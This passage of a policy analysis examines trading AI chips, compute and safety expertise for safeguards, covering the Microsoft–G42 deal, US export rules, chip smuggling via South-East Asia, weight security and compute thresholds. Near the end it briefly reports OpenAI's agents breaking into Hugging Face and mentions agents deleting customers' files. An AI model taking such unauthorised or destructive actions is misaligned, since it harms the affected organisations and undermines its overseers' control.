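| What the supplier can withdraw | Repairs, software updates and the next generation of chips | The service, within minutes, but the machines only if the local government lets them leave | The service, within minutes |
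| What the recipient keeps | The chips and every model trained on them | Models it trained and downloaded, and the chips if it seizes them | Models it trained and downloaded |

Unlike a customer with hosted access to a model, a customer who rents compute brings its own software, trains its own model and downloads the weights. The supplier can end the rental, but it cannot get that model back. A large training run is hard to disguise, because thousands of chips work on one job for weeks. It is much harder to see what the model is learning, because business customers expect the supplier not to read their data.

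Often a third company owns the chips. For example, a cloud firm in Singapore or Malaysia buys them from an American seller and rents them to its own customers. The seller then cannot control the machines or see who uses them, and has to rely on the cloud firm's promises.

### Microsoft and G42

Promises about security and diversion require the recipient to guard its chips, screen its customers and keep China out. These promises protect the technology, but a recipient that keeps them can still train a dangerous model on its chips. Promises about AI safety limit what the recipient itself does with AI, for instance by requiring it to test its models for dangerous capabilities.

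In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company overseen by the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024).

G42 had made what was probably its biggest concession a few months earlier. According to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*, the company announced in late 2023 that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms and selling its investments in China, because American officials feared that China could get American technology through G42. This promise addressed diversion, and outsiders could check part of it because shareholdings and equipment purchases leave records.

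The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which, despite its name, is a contract between companies, though they consulted both governments closely. Microsoft (2024) described it as binding them to "secure, trusted, and responsible" development and use of AI. In a later account, Microsoft says the agreement covers physical security and cybersecurity, export controls, customer checks, data protection and responsible AI. Only the last comes close to a safety promise. In that account, Microsoft does not name any dangerous capability that G42 has to test for, or any test result that would stop G42 from releasing a model.

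Microsoft says it has built a strong system for checking compliance, based on industry auditing standards. But it also planned to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. With that much at stake, it has a reason to overlook a partner's lapses, as does a government that sells reactors to keep an ally.

In return, the UAE got access to chips, at first under American control. With licences from the Biden administration, Microsoft built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country. In September 2025 the Trump administration let it ship newer GB300 chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s, which would almost quadruple the total. Microsoft uses these chips in its own data centres to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

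### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came closest to a general offer of compute in exchange for commitments in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sorted the world into three groups. Companies from 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo remained under strict controls, and every other country received an allowance.

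BIS set the allowances in units of "total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800.

| Recipient in the middle group | Allowance | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| A whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
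| A country whose government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

A government could double its country's allowance by assuring the US government that it would protect the chips. By far the largest increase was available to a company that became a "validated end user", which involved an intensive review and an agreement to adopt "concrete, verifiable, and robust security measures". By 2027 one validated company could have had more than six times the basic allowance of the country it operated in.

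BIS set the company allowances about 12 months behind the amount of compute it expected the most advanced models to need, so a company that followed every condition would still have been a generation behind. However, several validated companies could operate in the same country, each with its own allowance. The rule also required an American company with the widest authorisation to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and to put no more than 7 per cent of it in any one country outside the allied group.

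Nearly all the conditions concerned security and diversion, and a government could have doubled its allowance without regulating any AI developers. BIS's safety argument was that delaying the spread of model weights and the largest clusters of chips would give developers time to understand each generation of models and build protections.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS began to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). According to the research firm Kharon, one stated reason was the rule's effect on relations with the dozens of countries it had put in a second tier. The complaint had some force, since Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were in the same tier as Saudi Arabia. Because nobody enforced the rule, it provides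 no evidence on whether larger allowances would have persuaded recipients to accept stricter terms.

### Individual deals since May 2025

The Trump administration turned to separate deals. During the president's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Belfield expected a single frontier training run to draw that much power in 2030. G42 would build the campus, and American companies would run data centres there.

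Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* reports that Microsoft expected its own licence to lead to Emirati access to chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department went further and allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, provided they met security and reporting requirements. These deals were closer to outright sales, so the supplier would have less control over the chips than it has over Microsoft's machines.

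The UAE made another commitment on 14 January 2026, when it signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes Pax Silica as the State Department's main economic security initiative and names Japan, South Korea and Britain among the other members. The declaration concerns trusted supply chains for AI, chips and minerals, so this commitment is also about security.

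In late 2026, chip exports to both Gulf countries still require American licences. A rule that took effect on 19 November restored the licence requirement for a group of countries that includes them. The US government can refuse the next shipment if a recipient breaks its terms, but it has not made shipments conditional on any published test of AI safety.

The United States has also offered China some chips on conditions, although it still bans sales of its most advanced ones there. Under a rule from January 2026, BIS considers certain sales case by case. The buyer has to screen its customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, and the seller has to list remote users linked to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory has to check that the chips match the licence application. This can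 catch a seller who ships more powerful chips than promised, but it gives the laboratory no information about the models the buyer will train.

### How chips reach China anyway

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median is almost three times the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country over three years, but the low end of the range would mean only minor smuggling. The estimates predate the 2026 investigations.

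Those investigations have found routes through South-East Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. A standard Nvidia AI server holds eight chips, so this case could involve more than 7,000 chips. Around the start of December, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips was one it had shipped to Malaysia (TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026)).

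The largest political dispute is about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in South-East Asia. American officials suspect it of passing advanced Nvidia chips on to China. According to the official timeline in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore police carried out checks at the company. The Justice Department then took over the case, which Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) describes as a criminal investigation.

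Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers shipped through its territory to Malaysia. Malaysian police began investigating in April 2025 whether smugglers were using the country as a transit hub or working through local proxy companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). In November 2026, AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reported that Malaysia's trade ministry was still working with customs to find out whether chips imported by Megaspeed's local unit had left the country. Chips are easy to count, but this helps only if someone keeps counting them after delivery. Megaspeed has announced an audit of its own stock.

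American politics may have slowed the response. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides. Washington had tolerated Pakistan's bomb for a similar reason. Suppliers also have commercial reasons for delay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

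### Renting compute across a border

A Chinese company can use chips it cannot legally import by renting them in a country such as Malaysia. Export controls developed around shipments, so they applied when a chip crossed a border and mostly did not cover its later use over the internet. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. The House has passed his bill to cover remote access.

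BIS had closed part of this gap in 2023 by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its foreign branches. On 31 May 2026 it reminded exporters that this requirement still applied, even though it had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. But a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre that someone else owned.

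The rule of 19 November 2026 deals with those rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in China or another listed country. That is about 760 H100s, or fewer of the newest chips. The limit allows much ordinary business but is far below what a frontier training run needs. A separate exemption covers the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

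Under the rule, an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several small sites, because data centres that share work count as one. It also cannot buy chips for permitted customers and later use them for Chinese customers without a licence. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

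Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American companies operating in these countries are exempt if exporters file monthly reports. Washington may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting their exports to the United States. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, which offered governments a larger allowance for cooperating, the new rule mainly threatens them with losses if they do not. Washington could still reward cooperation by promising to take a country off the licence list once its customs service can show where the country's chips are.

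According to BIS (2026), the rule aims to bring restrictions on remote use into line with those on physical shipments. The limit depends on data-centre operators knowing who their customers really are, and a Chinese company can hide behind a front company. Morrison Foerster also describes the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal as contestable. Recipients may hesitate to invest in a data centre if they think Washington could later object to customers it had seemed to allow.

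### Keeping weights safe abroad

A company may run a model in a foreign data centre to give local customers faster answers or to keep their data inside the country. It normally keeps a copy of the weights there, which creates a risk that selling only chips does not.

A hacker might steal the weights over the network. An employee might copy them for money or under pressure from a local intelligence service. The host government could also send soldiers to seize the building. Quiet theft is more dangerous than seizure because the thief can copy and use the model for months before anyone notices, whereas the supplier would know about a seizure immediately and could cut off the site.

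If the supplier encrypts the model's weights and keeps the key in its own country, someone who steals a machine can't read them. But the chips need the weights in usable form while the model runs, and a government that controls the building can attack the running machines with laboratory equipment. Some newer chips keep data encrypted even during use, but a supplier would have to decide whether it trusts that protection against an opponent with plenty of time and physical access. The supplier can also limit how much data leaves the building, so that a large file of weights would take much longer to smuggle out.

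In January 2025, BIS warned that a terrorist group with an advanced model's weights could have the model's abilities permanently, and that a single theft could lead to copies all over the world. The Diffusion Rule therefore required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. BIS would normally refuse a licence for exports outside the allied group.

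Companies from allied countries could avoid the licence requirement, even for data centres outside those countries, if they took specific security measures. BIS gave them until January 2026 to comply, but the government stopped enforcing the rule eight months earlier. The November 2026 rule formally removed the export category for weights. The US government would now probably have to use individual orders, such as the one it sent to Anthropic in June.

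The abandoned rule exempted any closed model that was weaker than the best model anyone could download, because nobody would have a reason to steal it. A supplier could use the same test to decide which models to host in the recipient's country, and serve its better ones from home. The recipient would have a slower connection to those better models and would have to send its data abroad, but if it raided the local data centre, it would gain little beyond the chips.

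### Dependence or a rival base

Supporters of chip exports argue that these sales keep recipients dependent on the United States. The buyer writes software for American chips, trains its engineers on them and then buys the next generation. If the United States refuses to sell, the buyer may turn to China and accept Chinese technology and terms. Supporters of the Saudi nuclear agreement make the same argument about reactors.

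The evidence from the data centres in South-East Asia weakens the warning about China for now. Chinese companies rented American chips there, and smugglers took great risks to bring more into China, so China probably has few comparable chips to spare for foreign buyers. A refusal in 2026 would therefore hurt a recipient more than it might in five years, if Chinese chipmakers catch up by then.

Sharing computing power also creates less dependence when the recipient owns the chips. Unlike most power reactors, chips need no imported fuel, so a country that owns them can keep training models after a cutoff, much as India kept CIRUS running. It falls behind only as others buy better chips. A country that relies on an American company's data centre loses the service at once, unless it seizes the machines. Selling chips to G42 and Humain therefore provides less immediate leverage than Microsoft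 has through its own data centres in the UAE.

Critics worry most about what recipients build around the chips. A campus the size of Abu Dhabi's takes years to plan and needs a large power supply, cooling and many skilled staff, all of which the recipient keeps if the deal ends. Its power lines and cooling plants could then serve Chinese chips, and its engineers would already know how to run a large training cluster, so the supplier would have built most of a rival's data centre.

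The Chinese developers' experience supports both sides. They used rented American chips to train models that compete with American ones, as critics of exports would expect, but they also came to rely on those chips. The Business Times cited unnamed sources saying that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas access. The United States therefore has considerable leverage over a leading Chinese developer. It let that dependence grow without getting any safety commitment from Moonshot, and the rule of November 2026 does not make one a condition of continued access.

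## Sharing expertise and safety methods

Expertise is the hardest thing for a supplier to take back. Washington can stop Moonshot from renting American chips, but Moonshot's engineers will still know how to train a large model. AI engineers, like nuclear engineers, carry much of their skill in their heads, where a supplier can't monitor it or cut off access to it.

A supplier can still choose what to teach. It could train a recipient's engineers to build models, show them how to make models safe, or help them test for dangerous capabilities. All three help the recipient build stronger systems, but to very different degrees.

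### What else the knowledge is good for

Teaching people how to build models helps the recipient most. In 1998 Microsoft set up a research laboratory in Beijing, now called Microsoft Research Asia. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite it in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* as the most prominent case of an American AI venture that strengthened Chinese industry. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train neural networks with many more layers. Developers everywhere benefited, including American ones, so the knowledge also flowed back to the supplier.

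A recipient can now get much of this training from published papers and university courses, or by asking a frontier model. Anthropic tried to withhold some of it by placing hidden limits on Fable 5's help with building frontier AI. A supplier can still offer mainly practical experience of very large training runs, which few people outside the leading companies have.

Methods for making models safe are harder to judge, because many of them also make a model more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer starts with a model that has only learned to continue text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. People compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one in each pair. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. The first model learns to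 refuse requests for help making a nerve agent if people mark down answers that provide it, and it learns to follow instructions if people reward answers that do what the user asked.

The gain in usefulness can be large. When OpenAI applied the method to its GPT-3 models in 2022, human judges preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original with 175 billion. The developer also decides what to reward. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that the method can teach a model Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as it can teach values Americans support.

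This method has been public for years, so a supplier would reveal little by teaching it. Sharing unpublished methods is more worrying. Some may come from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model and aims to provide evidence that the model is safe. According to RAND, discoveries in this field have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs. These designs help developers who are short of chips, including Chinese companies under export controls, without making models safer. Sharing them would therefore undo part of the supplier's own chip policy.

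Methods for protecting weights from theft add almost nothing to what a model can do. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could develop common standards for weight security, as they have for cryptography, while each keeps the details of its own defences secret. A supplier that lets others hold powerful models has good reason to teach them how to guard those models. But better security would also keep out the supplier's own spies, who may be its best source of information on what the recipient is building.

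People who test a model for dangerous capabilities try to find out the most it can do. The tests do not improve the model directly, but anyone can use the testers' techniques to get better answers. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks. The instruction is useful in tests, and some developers have since built it into their products.

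A test can also become training material. A developer training a model to break into networks needs somewhere for it to practise and a way to score its attempts, and AISI's Zero Energy network could provide both. The questions in tests for biological or chemical weapons may also reveal what a government's experts know about those weapons.

The supplier can reduce these risks by sharing its results and general advice without sharing the test itself. It could also run the test for the recipient, if the recipient were willing to hand over its model. Tests of whether a model produces false or biased content are much safer to share.

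### Locks for a rival's weapons

The United States faced a similar choice over nuclear safety. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Ding, 2024) examines when a country shares safety technology with a rival, using the history of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China.

The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on Ding's study, say this was possible because both countries could see the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons themselves.

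The United States shared the designs to protect itself, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans. This makes safety technology a poor thing to trade in an access-for-safeguards bargain. A threat to withhold it is hard to believe, because withholding it would also endanger the supplier.

More complex technology was harder to share. In Hatz's summary, Ding found that it required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A recipient can build a simple lock from a sketch without showing anyone its bomb. If the lock is part of the warhead's inner workings, an adviser may need to know how that warhead is built, and the advice may reveal a good deal about the adviser's own weapons. The recipient might also wonder whether the adviser had left a hidden way to disable the weapon.

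Specialists who already know each other are more likely to overcome such suspicions. American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify compliance with limits on nuclear tests, including in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons laboratories cooperated on protecting nuclear material, which required far more contact than describing a lock.

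The United States had no comparable history with China or Pakistan, which RAND says impeded cooperation with both, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. American officials were also reluctant to give Pakistan the locks because they feared that better control over its weapons would lead it to keep them at a higher state of readiness, increasing the overall risk.

These cases are too few to separate the effect of trust between scientists from that of better relations between governments. The closest cooperation with Moscow came after the Cold War, when political leaders wanted it and Russia badly needed help. China's case suggests that contact between experts is not enough. The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American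 non-profit organisation. Experts from both countries still met there in July 2026.

Many safety methods for frontier AI are probably easy to describe but hard to apply to another company's model without sensitive information. For example, engineers can explain in a few sentences the idea of a monitor that watches a model for signs of deception. But to make one work on another company's best model, they might need to know how that company trained it, which companies keep closely guarded.

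RAND therefore advises the United States to keep to less technical subjects with China, such as how to manage risk and report incidents. The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it, while American officials were still discussing how to design it.

Bucknall and colleagues reach a similar view after comparing four areas in which rivals might work together.

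| Area | Example | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about the other side's hardware, or a partner builds in a secret way to cheat |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A government bends the standard to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Running a shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build stronger models or plants a backdoor |
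| Evaluations | Developing tests of what a model can do | Techniques for getting more out of models spread, or the tests reveal secrets |

They consider verification and protocols the easier two to share. Protocols mostly record what all the parties already know, so sharing them gives away little. For the same reason, a country is unlikely to accept inspectors or restrict its AI companies in exchange for help with protocols.

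### What the safety institutes share

Governments that trust one another already test models together. In November 2024 they set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. They have since dropped "safety" from the name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network has refocused on the science of evaluation.

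The network had run three joint exercises by July 2025. In the pilot, members used testing software that Britain and Singapore had each developed. The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Cooperation is useful here because a supplier may know little about how its model behaves in a language that few of its staff speak.

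The third exercise tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) covers leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Cybersecurity is where a shared test could most easily help someone train a more dangerous model, so it matters that the participants were mostly close partners.

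The network's members shared software, staff time and lessons about how to test. As far as the institutes have said, taking part did not require a government to regulate its developers or admit inspectors. The network has also published its advice on best practice, so it could not withhold that advice from a member that behaved badly.

The United States is a member of the network, but it does not appear in the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises. It hosted a meeting of the network in San Diego in December 2025 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of Britain's AISI. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the centre, says the centre will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement. Shared tests for models could serve those interests, since American companies would find it easier to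 sell a model abroad if foreign governments accepted the same tests.

Kenya's participation is the closest these exercises come to training for a country with a small AI industry. Kenyan officials could learn by running tests alongside institutes with more staff and experience. Such help has wider political support. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, calling for more international help with building AI capacity in developing countries. The resolution is not binding and does not make help conditional on a recipient's safety rules.

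Wiaterek and Snoeij list weak infrastructure, gaps in education and uncertain regulation among the obstacles poorer countries face. They treat it as an open question which kinds of training would work best, and warn that sharing can create dependency. Miller's work on nuclear power suggests that some dependency is useful to suppliers.

For now, teaching officials and engineers in these countries is probably much less dangerous than the IAEA's technical cooperation was, because a country with skilled staff but few advanced chips cannot build a frontier model. The risk would grow if the country also received a large data centre, since its own people could then run it after a dispute with the supplier. Courses in testing models or investigating incidents would be safer than courses in training models, and they would help the recipient keep any safety promises it made.

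### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese researchers have cooperated far more than their governments have. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers. Their figures stop at 2022, and most American papers in the field had no foreign co-author. These researchers share ideas to solve a problem or publish a paper, and neither government gets a promise in return.

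The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was a real commitment to restraint, but it was mutual, and neither side gave the other technology in exchange.

At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the talks could give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. China presumably hopes to learn similar things about the United States.

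In September China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The trade talks took place in the United States less than two weeks after American agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

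Xi and Trump approved the idea later that month during Xi's visit to Washington. They set up a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. They would do so in the next round, planned around a summit in Shenzhen. This is the most technical exchange the two governments have proposed. Sharing how to organise a test would reveal little, but sharing the best ways to bring out a model's skill at cyberattacks could help either side build a model that is better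 at them.

Bessent described only plans, and they included no promise to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

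The two governments have agreed to exchange information for information. Bessent said he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". Such an exchange may be easier to arrange between rivals than a deal that trades access for safeguards, since neither side has to accept the role of recipient. But if one side stops sharing, the other's only recourse within the arrangement is to stop too.

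### Whether safer systems invite more risk

The American worry about Pakistan's nuclear weapons also applies to AI. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage a driver to go faster. If China's military had more reliable AI, it might use it in more important systems. A failure there could still cause a crisis, even if the AI failed less often than the AI that Chinese commanders had been unwilling to use.

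Suppose a new method halves the chance that an AI system causes a serious accident in a given year. If the recipient then uses three times as many systems, it should expect 1.5 times as many accidents. The method reduces total accidents only if the number of systems less than doubles. In a formal model of technology races described in Hatz's review, spending on safety can also raise risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

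Neither the arithmetic nor the model measures how much developers actually speed up. The main real example, the decision about Pakistan, shows only what American officials feared. The United States withheld the locks, so nobody found out whether Pakistan would have raised its readiness.

One argument for sharing safety methods is that a rival that lacks a method may go ahead without it, especially if it thinks it is behind. Americans could then suffer from an accident in a Chinese system, or from an attack by a criminal using a Chinese model that lacked good safeguards. Withholding may also achieve little, because Chinese researchers are likely to discover most of the same methods eventually. RAND accepts that this is partly true, but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up.

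Which side is right probably depends on why the recipient hasn't deployed AI more widely. An army may keep an AI system away from its weapons because the system makes mistakes. If the supplier shares a method that makes the system more reliable, it should expect the army to use the system more. The same applies to a company that is waiting to release an agent until the agent stops deleting customers' files.

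Safeguards against misuse, by contrast, are unlikely to win a company many more subscriptions. The company may release a model whether or not it has a good way to make the model refuse to help make a pathogen. Sharing methods for such safeguards should therefore reduce risk without encouraging much extra use. It would also make little sense for a supplier to reserve these methods as a reward for responsible countries, because careless developers' models need them most.

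## Checking and enforcing a recipient's promises

A supplier that trades models, chips or training for promises needs to know whether the recipient keeps them. A safeguard has to define the forbidden act, detect it in time, and trigger a response that the recipient would rather avoid. IAEA inspectors, for example, try to detect the loss of eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, early enough for governments to act before anyone can finish the bomb. No AI agreement defines a breach so precisely, partly because nobody has found a quantity that tracks danger as well as kilograms of plutonium do.

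### Defining the forbidden act

A capability threshold is the limit most closely tied to the harm a supplier wants to prevent. The recipient might agree, for example, not to release any model that can take over a defended company network without human help, and evaluators would test for that skill. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have policies that require them to tighten security if a model produces certain test results. But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that these policies cover what developers must do as their models improve and say little about who else may obtain the capability. A sharing agreement would have to add rules about that access.

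Capability tests also come late. Belfield notes that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. By then a thief may have the weights. The tests are also immature. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many important properties of a model may remain impossible to verify even if engineers find a secure way to test it and to confirm that it is the right model.

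A law could instead set its threshold by the amount of harm a model threatens. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft in which Anthropic proposed blocking models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That threshold is clear, but an inspector cannot observe harm that has not happened yet, so somebody still has to decide which test result implies it.

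A ban on named uses, such as attacking other countries' networks, would let the recipient have a capable model, much as the nuclear bargain let countries have reactors. Such a ban suits a technology that helps both defenders and attackers. The parties would have to define the banned uses carefully, since India and its suppliers could not agree on whether a nuclear explosion could be peaceful. A 2025 essay from the Carnegie Endowment finds serious objections to regulating either models or uses, and says rules on uses can be just as burdensome to follow as rules on models. To check compliance with a ban on uses, the supplier would also have to see how the recipient uses the model, which it can do only while it hosts the model and keeps logs.

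### Why training compute is a weak proxy

Governments have mostly set regulatory thresholds by training compute, which they measure in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

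*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for basing rules on compute. Large training runs need buildings and power supplies that outsiders can detect, governments can withhold the chips, and the computing operations can be counted. Developers also know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so a rule can apply before a dangerous model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between the risk that deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

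That compromise looks worse since Anthropic disclosed its own figures on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. A few days earlier, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had put leading models at roughly 10<sup>27</sup>, which is at least ten times too high for most Claude models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

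In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because the disclosure used the word "most". If so, a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> would cover Anthropic's best models but miss others that are nearly as capable.

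Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most because he believes it trains its models more efficiently.

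A lower limit covers more of the dangerous models but also more harmless ones. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, so the lower limit would cover this 2023 model even though anyone can download much stronger ones in 2026. Sacks objects that a lower limit could burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. One group of researchers cited by Ansari had recommended raising the European limit to 10<sup>26</sup>.

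Regulators would have to keep lowering any compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in about two years at the slow end of that range, or in about seven months at the fast end. The AI Act lets the European Union update its threshold but contains no automatic formula for doing so.

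Training compute also leaves out inference, the work a finished model does to answer a request. A model often gives better answers if it reasons for longer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers straight away may need only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that does much more work per answer. None of the threshold rules examined in the paper counts inference.

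These numbers also matter to a supplier of chips, because even a small allowance of chips does not keep a recipient below the lower limit for long. An Nvidia H100 running at about 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, which is fairly typical during training, performs roughly 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour. At that rate, 10,000 of them would complete 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a month. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import 1,700 each year without a licence, and that many could do it in less than six months.

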